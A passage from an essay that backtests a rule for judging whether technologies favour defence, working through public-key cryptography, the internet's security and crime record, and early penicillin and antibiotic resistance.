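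The benefit of arriving early can still be larger than this sum implies, by an amount the assessor has to guess. A vaccine that arrives ten years early is worth far more if somebody releases an engineered virus in those ten years. An early arrival may also have lasting effects, for example if people build their cities or armies around the technology.

### When the right answer is "no shift"

So far the discussion has assumed that an important technology must have helped somebody. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that it usually does. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, offers three kinds of evidence:

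- Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Viruses and ransomware still exist, but cyberattacks have neither died out nor come to threaten a large part of the internet's economic value.
- The share of the world's population killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. The rate was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.
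- The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no visible effect on biological attacks.

Tabarrok's explanation is that every attacker also has to defend something. For example, an invading army must hold the territory it captures, and hackers need good security of their own.

If this is right, a rule that never classified a technology as defensive would do well in the backtest, and many confident classifications would be wrong simply because little changed.

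Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) that deaths in war don't measure the balance. The balance is a relation between particular parties, and a strong defence can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He suggested looking at territory instead, because easier conquest should leave fewer and larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have controlled in the distant past. This might reflect better roads and tax collection as much as better weapons. O'Keefe also argued that a temporary advantage can be enough for conquest, and a conquered society gains nothing when the balance later returns to normal.

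O'Keefe's claim that the worst wars have become deadlier is weaker. His data contain no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but such wars occurred in every later century. A reader objected, and O'Keefe agreed, that older wars could be just as destructive for the countries involved but hardly affect the world total, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

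Readers of Tabarrok's essay raised a stronger objection about cybersecurity, which is that people decide how much to expose to attack. One reader argued that public-key encryption gave defenders a huge advantage and that businesses moved online because of it. Without it, the internet would be much smaller, and attackers might take about the same share of its value. We would therefore expect a flat record of losses if nothing had changed, but it might also follow a large shift between attack and defense if people adjusted their exposure in response.

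Tabarrok's follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance* (2024), makes the difficulty clearer. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to attack an American president. He argues that we shouldn't expect many more assassinations, because the Secret Service bought an armoured car and put presidents behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing the ship. Countermeasures limit the damage, but the balance can still shift. If the countermeasure costs $1 billion, the attacker has forced the navy to spend 100,000 times the price of the drones.

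Much of this disagreement comes from different standards. Tabarrok's evidence is mostly about direct harm, and he may well be right that large technological changes often have little visible effect on it. But the balance is about cost, and by that standard the rifle clearly helped the attacker. His argument does show that "no shift" must be a permitted result. "Cannot tell" should be a separate result, used when the evidence is missing or when people's adjustments could be hiding a change.

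Each of the four cases gets three scores, one for direct harm, one for attacker-defender cost and one for whole-system risk. Each score compares what happened over a stated number of years with what would have happened if the technology had arrived later, and can be "better", "worse", "no shift" or "cannot tell". Where the scores differ, the assessor reports the difference instead of averaging them, because an average would hide that a verdict was right about stolen bicycles, for example, but wrong about burglaries.

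## Public-key cryptography: protection that also serves attackers

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to share a key, the piece of information used to scramble and unscramble their messages. They couldn't send the key down the same line as the messages, because an eavesdropper would hear it too, so somebody usually had to carry it by hand. Armies and embassies could manage this because they knew in advance whom they would talk to, but a company writing to a new customer could not. Large networks also needed too many keys. For every pair in a group of 1,000 people to talk privately, the group needed 499,500 keys.

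In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way for strangers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. They were not quite the first to think of public-key encryption. According to van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out much of the same mathematics between 1970 and 1976, but the British government kept it secret until 1997.

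### How strangers agree on a secret

The method relies on the remainders left after division. Here is an exchange with very small numbers:

1. Ann and Ben openly agree to use 23 and 5. The eavesdropper hears both numbers.
2. Ann secretly picks 6. She raises 5 to the 6th power, which gives 15,625, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 8.
3. Ben secretly picks 15. He raises 5 to the 15th power, divides by 23 and sends Ann the remainder, 19.
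4. Ann raises Ben's 19 to the power of her own secret, 6, and divides by 23. The remainder is 2.
5. Ben raises Ann's 8 to the power of his own secret, 15, and divides by 23. The remainder is again 2.

They get the same answer because each has, in effect, raised 5 to the power 6 × 15. They can now use that answer, 2, as the key for an ordinary cipher.

The eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but she needs one of the secrets. With numbers this small, she can try the powers of 5 in turn and reach 8 on the sixth attempt. Diffie and Hellman calculated the effect of replacing 23 with a suitable prime number 200 binary digits long. Each calculation by Ann or Ben would take at most 400 multiplications, but the best attack Diffie and Hellman knew of would take about 10^30 operations. At their estimate of about ten cents per million computer instructions, the attack would cost about 10^23 dollars even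 if each operation took only one instruction. They had no proof that a faster attack was impossible, and said that finding one would break the system.

The exchange doesn't prove to Ann that she is talking to Ben, since someone who controls the line could answer in his place. Diffie and Hellman's other proposal, which helps with this, would give each user a pair of matching keys, one public and one private. Anyone could use Ben's public key to lock a message that only Ben can unlock. Ben could also apply his private key to a message to produce a digital signature, and anyone could use his public key to check that the message came from him and that nobody had altered it.

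Diffie and Hellman gave the example of a stockbroker who forges clients' orders to cover up unauthorised trades, or a client who disowns a real order after it loses money. A signature can settle such a dispute because only the client holds the private key, whereas with a shared key either person could have written the message. This was still a plan in 1976, and three researchers at MIT produced the first practical system of paired keys, RSA, in April 1977.

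### The verdict at the end of 1976

The harm to judge is an eavesdropper reading or forging messages between people communicating on an open line. American officials already took this harm seriously. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012), a 1976 presidential directive ordered planning to eventually give all users of public telecommunications a reasonable expectation of privacy. In early January 1977, Cannon's memo to President Ford, *Securing U.S. Telecommunications*, described how the government was moving its own circuits and those of defence contractors from microwave links to cable to make Soviet interception harder.

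The exchange meets the direct action criterion because it keeps the key from the eavesdropper by working as designed. It also meets the scaling criterion, because if Ann and Ben lengthen their prime by two binary digits, each calculation takes at most four more multiplications, but the eavesdropper's work doubles. The scaling result depends on nobody finding a much better attack.

Public-key cryptography also meets the distribution criterion, since users make their own keys and could keep using them if a government objected. They do depend on a public directory of keys that nobody can tamper with. Van Oorschot recounts that Diffie disliked systems in which a central facility handed out keys, because he thought cryptography should reduce the number of parties one has to trust.

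Asymmetric use is harder to judge. Diffie and Hellman did not discuss criminals or hostile governments using their method. But they cited David Kahn's 1967 history *The Codebreakers*, which describes how code-breaking helped the United States win the Battle of Midway, so an assessor in 1976 could see that governments might lose useful intelligence. The loss looked limited, because soldiers, spies and gang members usually know each other and could already share a key by hand. The new method helped strangers most, and most strangers who write to each other are doing ordinary business. The answer is therefore yes, though the evidence is thin.

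The method also meets the predictability criterion, because its stated purpose was narrow and its protection followed from the arithmetic. The verdict for 1976 is "defensive" in both runs.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, would probably have answered differently. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* quotes an internal NSA history, which recorded that the agency had regarded the technique as classified and that "Now it was out in the open." A 1977 letter warned the paper's publisher, a professional society, that presenting further work at a symposium might lead to prosecution under arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that the letter's sender gave only a home address but turned out to be an NSA employee. Hellman later recalled that, on the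 advice of Stanford's lawyer, he presented two papers himself instead of having his student co-authors present them.

In a 1979 statement reproduced by MIT CSAIL, the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, openly warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to gather signals intelligence.

The letter and the statement came too late to count towards the 1976 answers. Still, they suggest that an assessor inside the agency would have written "about equal" for asymmetric use, and the rule would then have produced no verdict. An outsider couldn't have checked that answer, because the evidence for it was secret. Inman later had second thoughts. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

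### The verdict at the end of 1996

By 1996 the dispute was about commercial products. The United States controlled encryption exports as munitions. Software companies could easily export certain ciphers with 40-bit keys, but stronger products faced tighter controls. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, which many businesses wanted, as 40-bit keys. Since 1993 the government had also promoted "escrowed" encryption, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that the police can obtain with legal authorisation.

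The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) examined the whole question for Congress. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and those 13 concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without the classified details. The report is therefore unusually good evidence for a backtest, although it covers cryptography in general and not only public-key methods.

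*Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, the chapter on police and intelligence in the National Academies' report, gives the case for worrying about encryption. Courts authorised only about 1,000 wiretaps a year, but the FBI credited wiretaps with preventing a gang from shooting down an airliner. One investigation into corruption and defence fraud that relied on them had led to 65 convictions. Other ways of learning what criminals say to each other are worse, because informants often have criminal records or have made deals with prosecutors, and an agent who plants a microphone may be in danger. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, warned that drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would soon be able to use the telephone without fear of being overheard.

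Intelligence agencies also faced the problem that even weak encryption makes interception expensive if everyone uses it. Suppose one message in a thousand is interesting, intercepting a message costs $1, and decrypting it costs $10. If only the interesting message needs decrypting, finding and reading it costs $1,010. If all thousand are encrypted, the agency has to decrypt them all to find the interesting one, and the total rises to $11,000. The formula comes from the committee, but the prices are invented.

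Preventing crime was also part of the case for wider encryption. For a dollar, a thief could scan about 10 billion words of computer-readable text, and a simple program could pick out the credit card numbers. American counterintelligence officials said that technical operations, such as computer intrusions and intercepted calls, accounted for the largest share of the economic and industrial information that companies lost. The National Research Council argued that encryption helps the police by preventing such thefts and supports national security by protecting banks, power grids and air traffic control.

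The committee called cryptography "a two-edged sword" but judged that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States, and that the government relax export controls gradually but not abolish them, partly to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust. It thought export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. Sandberg agrees that the controls largely failed, because people could easily move algorithms and code across borders and internet trade was growing.

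An assessor at the end of 1996 would again answer yes on direct action, scaling and distribution. They would also answer yes on asymmetric use, based on the committee's overall judgement. The committee's finding that criminals' use of digitally encrypted voice calls had not yet become a significant problem is weaker support than it appears, because the committee thought criminals mostly use whatever the public uses, and the public had hardly begun to encrypt its calls. An assessor who gave more weight to the FBI's forecast could reasonably answer "about equal" on that question.

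By 1996, the answer on predictability changes to no. Encryption had spread from diplomacy and war to most parts of society, so its purpose was no longer narrow, and a new harmful use had just appeared in print. In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (1996) pointed out that attackers could use cryptography, traditionally a defensive tool, for extortion. With public-key encryption, a malicious program could lock a victim's files so that only the attacker's private key would restore them. This idea, now called ransomware, came twenty years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

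| Question | End of 1976 | End of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct action | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric use | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Predictability | Yes | No |
| Verdict if unpredictability forces an abstention | Defensive | No verdict |
| Verdict otherwise | Defensive | Defensive |

The 1976 answer on predictability was reasonable but too confident. Ransomware follows directly from the defining feature of public-key encryption, that a person can encrypt something without being able to decrypt it. Someone could have seen this in 1976 without knowing anything about the computers of 1996, but Diffie and Hellman's paper contains no hint of it. An effect can follow from a technology's defining features without anyone noticing, so the reliability of a yes on predictability depends on how well the person answering can imagine such effects.

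Part of the evidence was even in the National Research Council's report. The former finance chief of an insurance company had installed a password only he knew, which froze the company's operations. He then demanded a computer, his last paycheque, a letter of reference and $100. The committee treated the case mainly as a reason for companies to keep spare keys.

### Protecting the holder and protecting the innocent

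Protecting whoever holds the key is not enough to make encryption defensive, because in ransomware the attacker holds the private key. The owner of the files is in the position that Diffie and Hellman's mathematics assigns to the eavesdropper, looking at data that she can't read. The mathematics works as well for the attacker as it does for a bank, because it separates people only by whether they have a key.

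Like the bulletproof vest, public-key cryptography protects whoever holds it, so whether it protects the innocent depends on who the holders are. In 1976 and 1996 it was reasonable to believe that most holders would be ordinary people with something to protect, but that could be false for another technology with equally protective mathematics. Buterin's hope for tools that keep people safe without assuming that good people are in charge covers the case of a government that wants to read everyone's mail, but not that of a criminal who uses the same tool to lock up a hospital's records.

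The National Research Council thought that signatures raised fewer difficulties than secrecy, because authentication did not create the same dilemma for the police. This was mostly right, since a kidnapper, for example, gains little from proving who he is. However, van Oorschot notes that by about 2013 the criminals behind the Zeus banking malware were using RSA to sign the commands they sent to infected computers. This stopped anyone else from taking control of those computers, including people who wanted to disable the malware.

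The FBI and the cryptographers disagreed about which users matter most. Police officers encounter cases in which a court has authorised a search but the suspect's files are unreadable, so to them encryption removes a power that the law deliberately granted. Cryptographers worry that thieves could steal any spare key made for the police. Van Oorschot warns against hasty remedies such as police "backdoors", and adds that few societies have banned cars because some drivers have deliberately run people over.

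The comparison with cars supports keeping encryption legal, but it does not show that the police are wrong about the harm encryption does. To judge that, one would want to know how many serious crimes went unsolved because of encryption, and how many more thefts there would have been without it. Corrigan-Gibbs, in *Keeping Secrets*, judges that both sides' concerns in the 1970s proved prescient, which seems fair. The intelligence agencies were right that public cryptography would make their work harder, and private companies did need it, as the researchers had predicted.

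### Scoring what happened

Public-key cryptography scores "no shift" on all three standards at ten years. Van Oorschot finds that it had little noticeable effect on society between 1976 and 1985, partly because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. As late as 1996, the National Research Council described cryptography as one of the least used technical safeguards.

After about 45 years, public-key encryption had become widespread. Netscape added it to its web browser in 1995, largely so that people could send credit card numbers safely. Van Oorschot cites figures showing that by early 2020, more than 90% of the pages that American users loaded in Firefox arrived over an encrypted connection. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on encryption from sender to recipient for more than a billion people, who did not have to install or configure anything.

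These figures measure protected messages, not prevented thefts. But the direct harm being scored is someone reading or altering traffic on an open line. A thief can no longer scan most of that traffic for card numbers, as he could in 1996, so the score for direct harm is "better".

Signatures also protect software updates from tampering. A computer checks the maker's signature before installing an update, so an attacker can't easily substitute a malicious version. A company can sign an update once, and every customer can check it with the same public key. By 2006 a single Microsoft update was reaching an estimated 300 million users. With shared keys, the company would have needed separate keys for each customer, at much greater cost.

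For the attacker-defender cost, the score is also "better" as long as the attacker is an eavesdropper. Mathematicians have found faster attacks since 1976, and users have responded with longer numbers or different mathematics. The advantage has lasted, though quantum computers may threaten it. (Attackers often avoid the mathematics altogether and steal the information before it is encrypted, or after it is decrypted.)

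Public-key encryption instead put the owners of files at a disadvantage against extortionists. *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung's 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, looks back on their warning about such attacks. An earlier extortion program, the AIDS Information Trojan, had failed because its unlocking key was in the program, where an analyst could find it. With public-key encryption, analysts could no longer recover the key this way, and careful backups became the main defence. Young and Yung had recommended backups, but some people replied that the attack was pointless or that no victim would pay. One reviewer dismissed their 2004 book as having "little practical use".

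By 2017, ransomware was estimated to be a $1 billion-a-year criminal industry. A hospital in Hollywood had paid $17,000 to recover its data, and the WannaCry attack had locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. The total damage is greater than the ransoms paid, because a hospital with no working computers is worse off even if it pays nothing.

Other criminals use encryption to hide. In one 2018 study that van Oorschot cites, 10% of malware samples encrypted their communications with the same protocol that protects online shopping. Tor is a network that conceals who is talking to whom. In another study, based on data from 2013, 44% of Tor's hidden services sold drugs, adult content, weapons, or fraudulent or counterfeit goods. Researchers still disagree about how much of Tor's use is illegal, partly because the network is designed to make this hard to measure.

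Whether these harms outweigh the benefits depends on what would have happened if the method had appeared later, say in 1986 instead of 1976. Ransomware would probably have become common at about the same time, because it also needed a payment system that was hard to trace, and Bitcoin did not exist until 2009. Secure online shopping might have come later, since banks were still wary of the new algorithms in the early 1990s and would have had ten fewer years to study them. The earlier arrival therefore looks better on this comparison.

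But the delay might not have lasted ten years. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently begun work on the same problem in 1974, and GCHQ had already solved much of it. Merkle later said that a world without public-key cryptography could still have had secure communications, but they would have been harder and more expensive to provide. Mobile phone networks, for example, protected calls with shared keys that the telephone companies managed centrally. Such central control would have suited the police better than public-key cryptography did, though Buterin would have liked it less.

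The largest missing figure is the value of the intelligence that governments could no longer collect. Much of it is secret, and some of it would concern attacks that never took place. The score on whole-system risk is therefore "cannot tell", though the evidence on timing leans towards "better". The 1976 verdict was right about eavesdropping and its cost, but a funder who relied on it would have had no warning about ransomware. The 1996 abstention would have reflected the uncertainty about whole-system risk, but it would have offered no help with the export rules then in dispute.

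## The internet: a general-purpose technology whose balance is still disputed

The internet is a worldwide collection of separately run computer networks that exchange data using common rules. One of its central ideas appeared in a 1960s plan for keeping military communications working through a nuclear war. But people now use the internet for almost everything, so it is a much harder case than public-key cryptography.

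### A network that could survive an attack

Paul Baran was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the United States Air Force. He wanted several hundred communications stations to be able to exchange messages after an enemy attack. If every message passes through one central station, an enemy can cut off all the others by destroying it. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Baran proposed linking each station to several neighbours so that messages could travel around the damage.

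He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations to find out how many links this would take. Even under very heavy attack, a network with about three times the minimum number of links kept almost all its surviving stations in contact, and adding many more links helped little.

Baran's stations would send data in small blocks of a standard size, each carrying its destination, its origin and a count of how many times a station had passed it on. A station could use these counts to determine which of its lines gave the shortest route to San Francisco, for example. If that line was busy or destroyed, the station would use the next best one. No central office would have to direct the traffic. Engineers now call this method packet switching.

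*Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, and Hackers* points out that many popular histories of the internet begin with this story. But the Defense Department's research agency set up the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, in 1969 so that researchers could share computers. It was also a place to test packet switching, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The planners consulted Baran but were not building his system.

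An assessor in 1964 would probably have called Baran's proposal defensive because it had a narrow purpose, acted directly on the loss of communications, and scaled well. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, had argued that adding spare parts at a steady rate can bring an exponential benefit if the parts fail independently. For instance, if each route between two stations has an even chance of surviving, four independent routes will all fail one time in 16, and eight will all fail one time in 256. The same criteria give quite different results for the network that researchers built for sharing computers.

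### The answers at the end of 1983

In 1983 the ARPANET adopted the internet protocols, the rules that let separate networks pass data to one another. The protocols carry any data between any two connected computers. Like the general-purpose computer, they do not act on any particular harm, so they do not meet the criterion of direct action.

For asymmetric use, the comparison is between the owner of a connected computer and a stranger who wants to break into it. The network carries login requests from colleagues and intruders in the same way, so the answer is "about equal".

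It would have been easy to answer yes, because users at the time were so trustworthy. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, David Walden, who helped build the network, recalls that anyone who misbehaved at one of the sites would have lost their job. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, remembers a 1972 meeting about a kind of caller ID for computer networks, which most attendees opposed because they thought users had a right to be anonymous. These are memories from nearly half a century later, and knowing about modern hacking may change how people remember such a meeting.

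Still, the military wanted more protection. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that the Defense Department had a working encryption system for a parallel network by 1976. In 1983 it moved its operational traffic off the ARPANET. Fidler says the department saw the network's growing size as a security risk, while the GAO says the ARPANET had become too heavily used. If Fidler is right, the users with the most to protect already distrusted the network's security.

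It is unclear whether the ARPANET met the scaling criterion, because nobody had much experience of attacks across networks. It did not meet the distribution criterion. Its protocols needed no central controller, but the Defense Department decided who could connect, and a university that lost its approval would have lost access.

The internet also fails the predictability criterion, because its protocols had no narrow purpose. Its designers did not expect the protocols to last. According to APNIC's *Failed expectations* (2023), the designers described the internet as an experiment and deliberately left security for its successor.

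### The 1988 worm and the opening to commerce

The internet grew from about 50 networks in late 1983 to more than 500 by the end of 1988. On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a convenience feature that let users move between trusted machines without typing a password.

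Press reports said the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those on the internet. The GAO traced this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT, which somebody had applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000 and estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told the GAO that a slightly different version could have.

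The response to the worm showed that a network without a centre can be difficult to defend. Many sites disconnected themselves, which kept the worm out but also made it harder for them to learn about repairs. Users did not know whom to tell. One manufacturer said it had to prepare about 12 versions of each repair for its different machines, and more than a month later several companies had reportedly supplied none. But the network spread repairs as well as the worm. Programmers at Berkeley posted them there in about a day, and university experts had removed the worm from most sites by the second evening.

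The National Academy of Sciences' *Computers at Risk* (1991) argued more generally that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them. The committee concluded that the advantage goes "heavily to the attacker until very late" in the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, published nearly three decades later, implies a similar pattern.

The committee also explained why computers became harder to protect once they were connected. An office could once protect a personal computer by locking the door or putting the disks in a drawer. On a network, a stranger could reach the machine whenever it was switched on, and its software had no defences because the designers had assumed it would be kept in a locked room. Owners of unimportant computers had little reason to secure them. For example, an intruder known as the Wily Hacker reached defence-related sites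 through several universities' computers, and the universities noticed no loss.

The committee warned that the past was a poor guide to computer security. It still expected great benefits from a national network and wanted to make it safer, for example by having manufacturers sell systems with security features already switched on. The Los Angeles Times' *Experts Call for Better Computer Security* (1990) reported the committee's view that American industry was "virtually oblivious" to the danger.

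Other people were more hopeful. Elon University and the Pew Internet Project later collected predictions about the internet made from 1990 to 1995. In *Why Predictions Matter*, an excerpt from a book based on the collection, Anderson describes Ithiel de Sola Pool, a researcher who had died in the mid-1980s but was still influential in those years. Pool expected connected computers to create a wide-open system of communication, and he feared that regulators would hold it back. He was right about the openness, but he expected the threat to come from governments, not from the network's other users. Anderson also notes that people who predict the effects of a new technology often hope to profit from it, so some of their predictions are partly advertising.

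The National Science Foundation paid for the main American research network. Between 1991 and 1995 it opened the way for commercial traffic and then left the long-distance links to private companies. An assessor at the end of 1995 would again answer no on the criteria of direct action and predictability.

Asymmetric use is the hardest question at this date. "About equal" seems the more reasonable answer, because the committee thought that better design could prevent much of the harm and knew of no successful systematic attack on a critical system, though it put this down to luck. Someone who relied only on the committee's remarks about attackers could answer that the internet harms better than it protects, which would make it "offensive" under the rule. Scaling remains unclear, since "very late" might mean ten years or a hundred.

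The answer on distribution changes to yes because hundreds of separate organisations ran their own networks, nobody managed the whole internet, and anyone could use the protocols without a licence.

| Question | End of 1983 | End of 1995 | End of 1995, judged only on surviving physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | No | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric use | About equal | About equal | Yes |
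| Scaling | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Distribution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictability | No | No | No |
| Verdict if unpredictability forces an abstention | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Verdict otherwise | No verdict | No verdict | Defensive |

The internet gets no verdict at either date in either run, so the forced abstention makes no difference. In the last column, the assessor instead names Baran's harm, the loss of communications when somebody destroys stations or links. The internet then passes the first three questions, provided that its owners pay for enough spare links, and only the forced abstention prevents a verdict of "defensive". This is a serious weakness in the test, because an enthusiast can always name a harm that the technology happens to reduce. Sandberg's warning about general-purpose technologies helps guard against this.

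### What the internet did to crime

On direct harm, the internet's score for surviving an attack is "cannot tell" after both ten and 40 years, since nobody has tried to destroy it with nuclear weapons. Most people who praise the internet do so because it gave billions of people cheap access to knowledge. By 1988 it had perhaps half a million users, mostly researchers, who could work with distant colleagues and use remote supercomputers that finished years of calculation in weeks. If lack of access to knowledge counts as a harm, the score is "better". But nobody designed the protocols to reduce that harm, and counting every benefit as a harm removed would let almost any useful invention pass.

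The internet's effect on the relative cost of attack and defense is clearer. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, argue that defenders had the advantage while they could lock the computer in a room, and lost it when networks gave distant strangers access. Someone with a connected computer can try thousands of targets from another country, without having to travel to each one as a burglar does.

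The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest official American figures on internet crime. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. In 2001 there were 49,711 complaints and $17.8 million in reported losses. Complaints rose about twentyfold and reported losses more than a thousandfold between 2001 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation or for the much larger number of people online.

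Fraud accounted for about 85% of the 2025 losses. Fake investments took $8.6 billion, and organised groups in Southeast Asia, some using trafficked people as forced labour, ran many of the cryptocurrency scams. In these cases criminals persuade victims to hand over the money, so fixing software flaws wouldn't help much. Some of this fraud would have happened by telephone or post without the internet. Total losses were also less than 0.1% of American economic output, which fits Tabarrok's view that attackers have not come close to ruining the internet's value. However, many victims never report a crime, and the FBI says that its ransomware figure of $32 million usually leaves out lost business and repairs.

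Complaints about money also miss espionage. Healey and Jain mention the SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached thousands of organisations through one company's software.

Defence showed signs of improving before the AI-assisted attacks of 2026. One security company found that the time intruders spend in a system before someone notices fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident. But most people can't afford the good defence that exists. Over the same period, small businesses have become twice as likely to suffer an incident, and the median loss has grown about fifteenfold.

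The score on cost is therefore "worse" at both ten and 40 years, at least for ordinary computer owners. A ten-year delay might have made less difference than this suggests, because criminals could have used other networks. In the early 1990s the equipment maker DEC had its own widely used system, and many governments backed a rival set of open standards called OSI. A delay might have given engineers time to build in better security, which some of the designers expected a later version to have. But the successor to the main protocol that engineers produced in 1994 kept most of the old design, according to APNIC.

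### Decentralised design and concentrated power

Whole-system risk also depends on who gained power. Billions of people now depend on a few companies for search, messaging and storage, even though the internet has no central control point and an admirer in 1995 could have expected it to weaken large companies and governments. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, co-founded a company to help people regain control of their data from such firms, Xconomy reports. Governments have gained power too, because they can order the companies that carry a country's traffic to block a website or hand over records.

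In a town with a grid of streets and one supermarket, everyone can still reach the shop by another route if workmen close a street. The street plan is robust in Baran's sense, but the supermarket's owner still sets the price of bread. Baran's own network would also have had no central control point, yet it would have served the Air Force, a centralised organisation.

Part of the change began in the network itself. APNIC describes the early design as symmetrical, like a telephone system in which every handset can make and receive calls. In the 1990s, addresses were running short, and many people connected only briefly over telephone lines. Engineers let home computers share addresses, which worked because those computers mostly requested things from servers and did not need to accept incoming connections. This sensible solution probably also made it more natural for people to keep their mail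 and pictures on somebody else's machine.

The 1995 answer on distribution was therefore correct about the protocols, which people could keep using if a company turned against them. But it was a poor guide to who would hold power, because that depended on services that mostly did not exist yet. Anyone who applies Buterin's criterion to a basic technology faces the same difficulty.

The internet's score on whole-system risk is "cannot tell" because the gains in knowledge are enormous, the losses to crime are large and growing, and nobody has a convincing way to weigh either against the power of a few firms and states. Sandberg's choice to list the internet among the technologies of unsettled value still looks right, as do the two abstentions. A funder would have learned nothing about fraud or espionage from the "defensive" verdict in the last column.

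Abstaining, though, would not have helped the National Science Foundation decide how to open the network. The foundation might have learned more by asking the five questions about a smaller proposal, such as the caller ID that Denning remembers. Denning thinks caller ID would have stopped many later attacks. But the Wily Hacker came in through university computers, so a system that identified only machines would have identified the wrong one. Identifying people would also have helped governments find their critics.

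## Antibiotics: a defence that weakens as it is used

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from growing. Their purpose is much narrower than the internet's, and few people doubt they have saved a huge number of lives. But bacteria that can survive an antibiotic become more common where people use it, so the drug tends to cure fewer infections over time.

### Penicillin by the end of 1945

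In 1928 a stray mould contaminated a plate of staphylococci, a common cause of infected wounds, in Alexander Fleming's London laboratory, and the bacteria around it began to dissolve. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (11 December 1945), Fleming explained why the mould's active substance seemed so promising. In his tests, only about 5% of staphylococci survived in human blood alone. When he added a little phenol, a standard antiseptic, all of them survived, because the phenol destroyed the white blood cells that fight infection but not the bacteria. Crude penicillin stopped the bacteria even when diluted to one part in 1,000, and did no extra harm to the white cells.

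Fleming could not purify penicillin. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team at Oxford did so about ten years later, but *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination* (Jain, 2025) reports that they needed 300 glass flasks to make a single gram. By the spring of 1941 they had treated five patients who would otherwise almost certainly have died, and three survived. One of the two who died had been recovering but relapsed when the penicillin ran out.

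Florey took the project to the United States that summer. Researchers there raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mould a waste product of cornstarch production, then doubled it with a strain from a rotting cantaloupe. American producers made 60 million units in May 1943 and 646,818 million in June 1945. An average patient needed about a million units, so monthly output had grown from enough for about 60 people to enough for nearly 650,000.

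Soldiers had priority for penicillin. Doctors at a Utah hospital used it to treat more than 200 wounded men with bone infections after sulfa drugs (synthetic antibacterials from the 1930s) had failed. The US Army then came to regard it as vital to the war. National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* reports that 2.3 million doses were made for the D-Day landing.

Resistance to penicillin appeared before most doctors had seen the drug. In 1940 Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham found that a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* made an enzyme that could inactivate penicillin, according to *The Silent Pandemic*. Two years later, researchers noted resistance in four strains of staphylococcus from patients, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*.

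Fleming warned in his Nobel lecture that microbes could become resistant to penicillin. He said it was easy to make them resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in the body. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little of it, and infects his wife with the streptococci that survive. She develops pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies. Fleming used the story to argue that anyone who takes penicillin should take enough.

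### The verdict at the end of 1945

The harm considered here is illness and death from bacterial infection. Penicillin meets the direct action criterion because it kills the bacteria inside the patient. It also meets the predictability criterion because its purpose was narrow and its main benefit followed from a property Fleming had measured, which is that it harms certain bacteria far more than it harms people.

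It fails on distribution. Unlike the owner of a solar panel, a patient uses up each dose of penicillin and needs another from a factory. The American government had shown how much control this allows in July 1943, when it divided the whole supply among the armed forces, the Public Health Service and researchers. (Other countries were soon building plants of their own, but an assessor in 1945 could only have guessed that.)

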